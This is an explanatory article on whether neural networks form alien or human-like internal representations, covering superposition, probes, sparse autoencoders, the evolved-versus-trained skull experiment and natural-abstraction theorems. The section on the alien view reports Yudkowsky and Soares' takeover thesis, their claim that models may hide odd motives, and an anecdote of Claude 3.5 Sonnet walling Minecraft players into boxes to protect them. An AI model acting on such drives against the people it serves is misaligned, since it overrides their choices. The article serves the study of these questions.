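# Whether deep-learning systems form opaque or human-like internal representations

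## What internal representations are, and what opaque and human-like mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many small calculations. The numbers it computes between input and output are its internal representations. Nobody designs these numbers or assigns meanings to them. Some researchers hold that networks represent the world in terms foreign to people, and in a form that people cannot read. Others hold that networks learn roughly the concepts that people already have. A third group finds a partial overlap between the networks' concepts and people's.

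### How training fills a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Engineers choose how many layers a network has and how they connect, but not its weights, which number in the billions or even trillions in a large language model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how training sets these weights. They start out random, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm nudges the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. An image classifier learns in much the same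 way, from the gap between its prediction and the correct label.

The error depends only on the output, so the neurons in the middle may end up computing anything that helps reduce it. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that when the middle layers of an image classifier sort pictures neatly by class, this is only a by-product. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that these systems are grown more than they are built.

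Researchers can print out every weight in a deep-learning system and record what every neuron does on any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But these records don't explain anything by themselves. A representation is opaque if people cannot read it with present methods, and its content may be either strange or familiar.

### Features as directions

For each input, a layer of 1,000 neurons produces a list of 1,000 numbers called the activity vector. Researchers usually mean this vector when they refer to the layer's representation of that input. The vector defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so for a layer of two neurons it would be a point on a plane.

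A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Much of the field works on the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the activity moves further along the direction the more strongly the property is present. When several features are present, their contributions add up. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activity vector is

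h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is the strength with which it is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Networks may also encode some things in ways that do not add up like this, but the hypothesis has served well enough that most of the methods below assume it.

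"Feature" is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems too loose, since "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand. This would decide in advance whether networks have opaque or human-like features, because only human ones would count. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They settle on the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular.

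### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons in a network stand for a single feature. Vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and to little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks harder to read. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 briefly describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, fewer than 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

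The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, here called dog, piano and rain, whose directions point 120° apart. To read a feature back, one measures how far the activity lies along its direction and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU does. The results are as follows.

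| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog read back | Piano read back | Rain read back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| piano | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog and piano | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron stands for a single feature. The first goes up for dogs and down for pianos and rain, and the second goes up for pianos and down for rain. But each feature is recovered exactly when it is the only one present. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their contributions cancel and the activity is the same as for an empty input, so, as Shi and colleagues note, no method of reading the activity could tell those two inputs apart.

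Whether it helps a network to store more features than it has dimensions depends on how rare the features are. If each of three features appears independently on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, and all three on one in a million. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of rarity when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real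 ones.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still at right angles. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it represents something the observer did not think of. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first, which gives xy. An observer who tests one number at a time will find a neuron that responds when either x or y is large, and may call it polysemantic when it represents x + y.

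A layer of polysemantic neurons can still be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". About 200 neurons carried nearly the whole effect when the researchers held the others at their average activity. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured activity after a step that mixes the neurons together. Measuring before that step reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. The result concerns how few neurons a task needs, and each of the 200 might still have several meanings, but it shows that whether a layer seems unreadable can depend on where researchers measure its activity.

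### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activity, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, without changing the network itself. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The usual kind is a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the neurons, so if it succeeds, the property is both present and easy to extract. A linear probe can fail even when the property is present, because in superposition a ReLU can sometimes recover a feature that no weighted sum recovers well. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further limits of the method.

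Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to name a property in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the activity alone and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them. People or other AI systems then try to work out what each direction stands for. Amodei mentions one that seemed to stand for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers disagree about how much of the activity such dictionaries capture.

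In an intervention, researchers change the activity inside a network while it runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. They may delete a feature, strengthen it, or copy the activity produced by one input into the network as it processes another. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

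These methods support claims of very different strength, and Shi and colleagues sort the claims into six levels:

1. Some method of reading predicts the feature from the activity better than a guess made without it.
2. A stated kind of reader, such as a linear probe, recovers the feature accurately.
3. Researchers have found the feature's actual direction.
4. A reconstruction, such as an SAE's, can replace the original activity without changing the network's behaviour.
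5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route that the researchers claimed.
6. The whole account predicts what happens in cases that nobody used to build it.

A good probe result belongs to level two. Many disagreements about whether a network "has" a concept arise because one side is arguing at level two and the other at level five. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires both kinds of evidence. He says that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies and removing it takes away what the concept contributes to the prediction.

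### Three questions that are easy to run together

Researchers ask whether networks resemble each other, whether they resemble people, and whether people can read them. A paper that answers one of these questions is often cited as an answer to another.

Two networks can have similar representations without those representations being human-like. For example, two image classifiers might both recognise sweaters by a fine texture that people never use, and any measure of similarity between their representations would then be high. Conversely, two networks that matched people in every respect would also have to match each other. But no network has been shown to match people in every respect, and two that resemble people in different respects may have little in common.

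Whether a representation is readable is a separate question from whether its concepts are human. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to the same file as a block of hexadecimal code. Both contain the lion, but people can recognize it only in the photograph. A network could hold human concepts in a form as hard to read as the code. Readability also depends on what the reader knows. A comment published with *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher, weak in thermodynamics, who studies a direction that tracks entropy. It rises when the system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher, who lacks the concept of entropy that other people have, classifies it as polysemantic.

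So human-like or alien is one question, readable or opaque is another, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Readable | Opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like | A detector for dog heads in a vision network, built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue | A "dog" feature spread over thousands of neurons, whose direction nobody has found |
| Alien | A neuron for x + y in a network that multiplies x by y | Whatever a classifier responds to when faint noise turns its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" |

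The dog-head detector is real. Olah and colleagues described it in 2020, and AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes the passage. The multiplying network is only mildly alien, since everybody understands x + y but hardly anybody uses it to multiply. The panda is the hard example. Freiesleben leaves open what such non-human concepts are and whether people could understand them even in principle. An example can also move from one cell to another. The "dog" feature becomes readable once somebody finds its direction, even though the network hasn't changed.

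### Four senses of human-like

Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and an alien concept stops being alien once somebody learns it. The definition covers whether people have a concept, but not how closely a network's version matches theirs. When applied to that match, "human-like" can mean at least four things, which the concept "dog" can illustrate.

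In the simplest sense, a network's concept is human-like if it covers the same things as the human concept. For example, its dog feature would be active for chihuahuas and Great Danes but not for wolves or plush toys.

A network can also match people in which things it represents as similar. Most people would say that a dog is more like a wolf than like a mop. The network matches this judgment if its activity for dogs is closer to its activity for wolves than to its activity for mops. Training does not guarantee this match. Freiesleben notes that one common way of scoring errors counts every wrong answer as equally bad, even though mistaking a leopard for a cheetah might seem a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant. Training with that scoring rule does not directly reward a classifier for representing dogs as similar to wolves.

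People and classifiers can also differ in which changes to an image affect what they recognize. People still see a dog when the light fades, when the background changes from lawn to snow, or when someone adds noise too faint to notice. Classifiers have failed when the background changed or faint noise was added. Freiesleben cites one that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a case in which faint noise led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon.

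Finally, a concept has a use in reasoning. Someone who hears that the animal next door is a dog expects barking, infers that it is a mammal, and may decide not to leave meat on the step. This is close to what Freiesleben calls the functional role of a concept. In his example, a child has learned addition if she can solve sums she has never seen before.

A network can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A classifier that labels every dog in a test set correctly by the texture of its fur has perfect coverage on those photographs, but it will miss a shaved poodle. A second classifier might recognize dogs despite shaved coats, snow and image noise, yet represent Hungarian sheepdogs, whose coats hang in cords, as more similar to mops than to other dogs. In a language model, a probe might pick out every sentence about dogs, even though deleting the feature it found changes none of the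 model's answers about them. The feature would then have human coverage without human use. Conversely, a model could draw all the right conclusions from "this is a dog" but also apply the concept to foxes.

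## The view that learned representations are alien and opaque

The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its thesis, as quoted in a Lawfare review, is that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. One of their main reasons is that such systems are "grown, not crafted", which they take to mean that people cannot read them and that their internal workings are unlike a human mind's.

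*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. It says that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in the program, and that research on trained networks has reached less than a thousandth of that level, though it admits that this figure was not calculated. Knowing the arithmetic of each neuron doesn't provide that understanding, just as knowing about quantum fields doesn't help someone who wants to learn how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. That person needs an explanation of the gears.

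Hardly anyone in the field disputes the general point. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work is like growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed without any idea how the plant works. The tools have improved since then, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models is getting really hard and will need new techniques (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

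Representations that people cannot read directly may still have familiar content, as in the supplement's main success story. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the units most active during the answer had previously responded to dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. In the Bible, verse 9:11 does come after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed these units, the model answered correctly. It had applied ordinary human concepts in the wrong place, an error that people could not have seen from the weights but can easily understand once it is explained.

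In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to argue that language models are alien. An excellent actress can learn to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual without getting drunk herself, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. A language model likewise learns to predict many people, which they argue takes different machinery from being one person. Soares told the magazine Persuasion that AIs may be more like a strange alien organism than a traditional computer program.

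Most of this concerns a system's motives rather than its concepts. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes human-like concepts more salient to a model. But they think this helps little, because a model can learn facts about the word "kindness" without steering toward what people mean by it. The view that the concepts themselves are alien needs further support, and there are three main arguments for it.

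### Training fixes the outputs, not the inside

The argument from underdetermination runs as follows.

1. Training changes a network's weights only in response to errors in its outputs.
2. Many different internal arrangements give the same outputs on the training data.
3. Few of these arrangements use concepts that people would recognise, and training does not favour those few.

Therefore, a network that gives human answers probably does not reach them through human concepts.

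Two networks can produce the same outputs but compute them differently. Suppose a network has to output the height of a symmetric hill, 1 − |x|, at every position x between −1 and 1. It could compute |x| and apply one slope to both sides, or it could use one rule for the left, 1 + x, and another for the right, 1 − x. Testing the outputs cannot distinguish these two networks, but changing a number inside them can. Doubling the slope in the first gives a steeper hill, 1 − 2|x|, which is still symmetric, while doubling one of the two slopes in the second gives a lopsided hill.

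In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to motives. They look at unusual cases because, in typical ones, an AI that wants to help would act like an AI with odd drives that usually lead it to help. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. The anecdote comes from a social media post, and a clumsy idea of protection would explain the behavior as well as an alien drive would.

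The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the third. The arrangements that training finds most easily may also be the tidy ones. Testing this would require two networks with identical outputs and a way to see everything happening inside them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found such a pair in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Both are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces a picture.

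The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so it is a complete record of what the network does. Researchers can also picture each neuron inside the network by plotting its activity at every pixel, with red for low and blue for high. The picture of a neuron that computes |x| would have two mirror-image halves. In a language model, by contrast, researchers can sample a neuron's responses to only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

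One of the two networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favourites, and the site mutated or crossed the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Its algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and occasionally added neurons and connections. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors became left-right symmetric early, between steps 20 and 36, then looked something like a face, and only later looked like a skull.

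To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent, the usual way of setting a network's weights, to train it to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps on a 256-by-256-pixel image, the two networks' skulls looked identical.

The neurons in the two networks looked different. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct pictures. The trained network contained far more, with irregular patterns, and symmetry did not appear until the output layer.

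Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied a single weight over a range of values and redrew the image each time. In the evolved skull, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained skull, every weight produced meaningless distortions, nearly always breaking the symmetry. They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple swung the stem around the top of the fruit and changed nothing else. In the trained apple, weights that changed the size of the fruit also altered the stem, and the colour of the stem changed with the colour of the background. The researchers chose which sweeps to print but published the full set.

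They call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is *fractured* if it splits what should be a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, like the two separate slopes of the hill. It is *entangled* if things that should vary independently affect each other, like the colours of the stem and the background. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained toward a fixed objective tend to develop both faults. The evolved networks approach the opposite ideal, a unified factored representation, which represents each regularity once and keeps separate things separate.

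If the hypothesis holds for large models, a network might use one procedure for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. It could then learn a better method in calculus without improving its arithmetic in physics. It might also apply a rule correctly where training examples were plentiful but fail to apply it where they were scarce.

Kumar and colleagues checked several obvious objections. One is that the trained network may have been orderly, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons, like the features at an angle described in the previous section. When the researchers re-plotted each layer along the main directions in which its activity varied, the pictures became only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one draws the axes, still distorted the trained skull and gave sensible variations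 of the evolved one. Training with ReLU neurons alone produced skull-like shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out at the end.

The problem may come from optimizing directly toward a target, whatever the algorithm, rather than from gradient descent in particular. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to evolve networks toward existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. Those networks ended up with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

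### From one skull to a large model

The experiment shows that networks with the same outputs can have very different internal representations, and that ordinary training does not always produce well-organized ones. There are at least three reasons to be cautious about extending this result to language models.

The training data matters most. The trained network received the colour of all 65,536 pixels of a single image. It never had to predict a missing half, so nothing in its training favoured learning that skulls are symmetric, and two separate halves worked as well as one rule. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls would save a lot of capacity by representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, but they have not done it. They also discuss grokking, in which a network that has memorised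 its training examples later switches to a general rule, and note that it seems to depend on getting the training settings right. They argue that more data will not fix everything, because data is always scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where new ideas would be most useful.

The comparison network is also unusual. Picbreeder's visitors saw only images, not neurons, but those images included the mutated offspring of earlier ones. A network whose mutations looked sensible therefore had more chances to survive than one whose mutations were noise. Over many generations this favours networks in which single weights control things that people notice, which is what the sweeps measure. The evolved skull shows that human-like internal representations are possible, but not what a network would look like if neither human taste nor a fixed target had shaped it.

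The activation functions cannot explain why the two skulls differ, because the trained network had the same functions in the same layers as the Picbreeder network. They do make a tidy solution easier to express than it would be in a typical large model. Picbreeder's neurons could use sines, cosines and bell curves, and a single bell-curve neuron can produce symmetry because it gives the same value at x and −x. The test with ReLU neurons had no evolved ReLU network to compare against. The evidence comes from three images and relies on judging pictures by eye.

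For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour. When they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered correctly all three times. When they asked it to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that it had learned a single procedure for adding, or only that its separate procedures covered more cases. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but could not do the same for an ape's hand.

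These tests are weak. Each has only a few trials, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and the failures have other possible explanations. Replacing "I" with "you" in "I am coming" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a model with a strong habit of writing correct English will tend to change "am" as well. A person might do the same. Pictures of human hands are also far more common than pictures of ape hands, so having fewer examples to learn from could explain the failure even if the model doesn't have two separate procedures for thumbs.

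The evidence from inside networks is better. Kumar and colleagues point to a network trained on a great many games of Othello, which learned to track the state of the board. Later work found that it did so partly through many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. Plentiful data did not produce one general rule here, though the network was small and played only one game. Kumar and colleagues also cite work on a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. This seems weaker evidence that learned representations are alien, because people estimate sums too.

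No one appears to have published a measurement of fracture across a large language model yet. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) examines the hypothesis only in theory. It groups together all the representations that give the same observed outputs, and then the smaller set that also respond alike to interventions. Fractured representations are in the first group but not the second. Networks can therefore agree on every observed case but respond differently when someone changes something inside them. This suggests a direct test, in which researchers alter the part of a model that adds pencils and check whether its sums of chickens change in the same way. If they don't, the model has at least two procedures for one concept.

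Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fracture and entanglement. Elhage and colleagues' work on toy networks suggests a simpler explanation, that features overlap because each is rarely active and the network has too few dimensions to represent them all separately. If so, each feature could still be a single, unbroken concept.

Fracture is not obviously inhuman either, since people also learn a rule in one setting and fail to use it in another. Kumar and colleagues believe that people limit fracture by learning things in a sensible order and reorganising what they know, but they do not compare networks with brains. Their experiment is much better evidence that a network's representations can be disorganised than that they are alien.

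### Different senses, bodies and goals

The argument from difference does not depend on how tidy the inside is.

1. The concepts that a learner forms depend on what it senses, how it learns and what it needs.
2. Networks differ from people in all of these respects.

Therefore, networks probably form different concepts.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, supports the first premise by pointing out that there may be many ways to divide up reality. People do it according to their needs and the structure of their brains, and an alien might find some of their divisions pointless. The second premise seems plainly true of bodies and learning rules, since a language model has never been hungry or cold. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share a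 basic structure. A network lacks that structure and must learn to predict people from scratch.

The argument is much weaker for inputs, at least in language models, because their main input is text that people wrote using human concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training on so much human material plausibly gives models many quite human-like representations early in their development, including of helpfulness and honesty. He cites as support that interpretability research often finds features people can understand, but warns of serious selection effects, since researchers look for such features and report the ones they recognise. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, lists several reasons to expect alien minds, including the number of differences between people and AIs and the speed of computers, but concludes that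 the training data matters more.

The analogy of the actress also counts against the view that models' concepts are alien. She needs an excellent concept of drunkenness to predict who in the bar will slur, weep or start a fight after the fourth glass. She isn't drunk, but her concept covers the right cases and supports the right inferences. The analogy shows that one can represent a state without being in it, which matters for motives and feelings, but it gives no reason to think that a model's concept of drunkenness differs from ours.

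Models' behaviour offers evidence both for and against the view that they are alien. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* reports almost no deep alienness in language models beyond what their different circumstances would explain, though its author had expected to find it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that companies train their models to seem normal, and that the strangeness keeps showing anyway, as when GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models praise. Carlsmith objects that people worried about AI often count the strange cases as evidence and ignore the ordinary ones. He adds that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits, so finding a tangle in a network does not show that the network is alien. Yet he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange to anyone who really understood them.

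### Concepts that people never formed

The argument from better prediction is about where networks are heading.

1. Training rewards accurate prediction.
2. In some domains, concepts that people have never formed would predict better than the ones they have.
3. A sufficiently capable network would find those concepts.

Therefore, as networks improve, some of their concepts will move away from ours.

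The history of science supports the second premise, since physicists have repeatedly replaced their basic concepts with better ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist who travels to the year 500 with a bag of electronics and tries to explain how they work. People trying to interpret an advanced AI might be in the same position as the physicist's audience.

But the essay limits the argument to certain kinds of concept. For things that people perceive directly, such as dogs and tables, there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people already use. The concept of a dog has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, even though physics has changed radically. Theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics are much more likely to become alien. So are concepts made for a special purpose, like "pawn", which nobody would think of before inventing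 chess. The amount of computation a concept requires also matters. Quantum mechanics is more accurate than classical mechanics, but using it on a cannonball would waste computation.

In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. This is hard to illustrate because any example he gave would be one that a human had thought of, so he imagines ants trying to align humans with the ants' interests. The analogy makes the worry vivid, but it cannot show that any actual network has alien concepts. Evidence for that has to come from systems that already outperform people at something.

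This argument is also in tension with the one from underdetermination. If better prediction requires particular concepts, accuracy at least partly determines which concepts a network learns, whereas it does not if many arrangements predict equally well. Both views could be true if networks are a patchwork where data is scarce and find the best concepts where it is plentiful. But for dogs, tables and much else in everyday life, the best concepts may be the ones people already have, in which case networks would become more human-like as their predictions improve.

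## The view that learning converges on human-like concepts

If people already have the best concepts for most of everyday life, networks that predict well should end up with similar ones. At least four arguments lead to this conclusion. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues from the way physical systems influence each other, and a group at MIT argues from what training rewards. Chris Olah and his colleagues noticed that the same features kept turning up in different vision networks. The simplest argument is that people made most of the training data. Some of these arguments could be right and others wrong, and they imply different things about networks that learn from something other than human text and labels.

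### Natural abstractions

Describing every atom in a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, as the introductory site AISafety.info points out, but a car designer needs only a few, such as the wheel's size and how it turns. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the world works like this, and that different minds therefore settle on the same summaries. He splits it into three claims:

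- The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of learners, including neural networks, come to use roughly the same summaries.

The best support for the first claim comes from physics. When many balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, a tiny error in the angle of one ball grows with every collision, and soon nobody can predict where any particular ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Chaos makes the other details unpredictable, so they are of no use to someone across the room.

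Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical and the third partly mathematical. Most of the mathematical work so far concerns when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's.

### Natural latents and the two coins

A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every outcome but may explain the outcomes with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

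Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁), the uncertainty about Λ in bits that remains after seeing X₁, is zero. In practice, both conditions hold only to within a small error.

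For example, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 200 times. Alice sees only the first 100 tosses, and Bob only the second 100. Alice counts 68 heads and Bob counts 73. Both conclude that the coin is the 70% kind, although they saw none of the same tosses.

The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy very nearly. Before the first toss, the best forecast for Bob's batch is 50 heads. Learning that Alice got 68 heads raises the forecast to 70. Mediation holds because someone who already knew the kind of coin would have forecast 70 anyway, so Alice's result adds nothing. Redundancy holds approximately because a 70% coin gives 50 heads or fewer in only about one batch in 45,000. On average, 100 tosses reduce the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to about 0.00006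 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any latent that mediates between the two parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ′, then Λ′ is something they have in common. A mediator Λ accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Λ′. When these conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ once Λ is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the two kinds of coin, this bound is about 0.0001 bits.

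This guarantees translation between learners who think in different terms. Suppose Bob has no concept of kinds of coin and just memorises his 100 tosses. His list trivially mediates between the two batches, and Alice can still recover her concept from it by counting heads. If her concept were instead "the kind of coin, plus whether the first toss came up heads", it would still mediate, but she could not recover it, because Bob's list doesn't include the first toss. Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

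Their own example is a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1. An observer tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch nearly always reveals which side won in the first. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are close to fair, so by the theorem the bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits. But neither quantity is fully natural. The winning side does not mediate, since someone who knew that heads won both batches would still expect a more lopsided second batch after seeing 950 heads in the first. The exact bias is not redundant, because 1,000 tosses determine it only to within a few percentage points. Most concepts are probably more like this coin than like the two kinds in the bag.

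The theorem shows that learners could translate a natural latent, but not that they would use it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they would. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to represent it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest quantity that is redundant, so it suits a learner that has to work when some of its inputs are missing.

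### What the theorems assume

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's earlier results and found several gaps. The theorems applied in infinite limits, whereas real learners deal with finite systems. They did not cover how a learner encodes an abstraction, and they depended on the choice of variables used to describe the world. There had also been hardly any experiments, although Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical.

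Wentworth agreed with most of this but disputed the point about variables. He thinks physics strongly favours describing the world region by region, because things mostly affect their neighbours. One reviewer answered that physicists also describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a sensible description that combines information about particles that are far apart.

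The 2025 theorems fill one of the gaps by allowing for errors in finite systems. They still assume that the two learners make the same predictions, that they divide the world into the same parts, and that each learner's latent explains all of the connection between those parts. Often no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped to cover looser latents, which the data determine only probabilistically. They believed they had proved that a strict latent exists wherever a looser one does, but an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof and leaves the problem open.

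The theorem requires both learners to make the same predictions. The two networks that draw the same skull agree on every pixel, but there is only one picture, so neither half of it was ever uncertain, and seeing the left half gives no information about the right. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing of interest about how either network represents symmetry. Even where it does apply, it guarantees only that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, and that function might be extremely complicated. A network could contain the human concept of a tree, in the sense that the concept could in principle be computed from the network's activity, and still be thoroughly opaque.

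### Useful for what?

A summary that is useful for one purpose may be useless for another. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the rim. They see the same board and have the same small memory, but A would benefit from the concept "top half" and B from "central square". This is a thought experiment, and the essay does not report training either player.

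A reply published with the essay accepts that narrow players will differ. According to the reply, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions, and a weak or specialised learner picks up a few of them while a generally capable one needs nearly all. For instance, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to need both concepts as they became more capable. A learner could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. If both players in the pixel game share a board, A has to predict B's moves and so has a reason to learn "central square".

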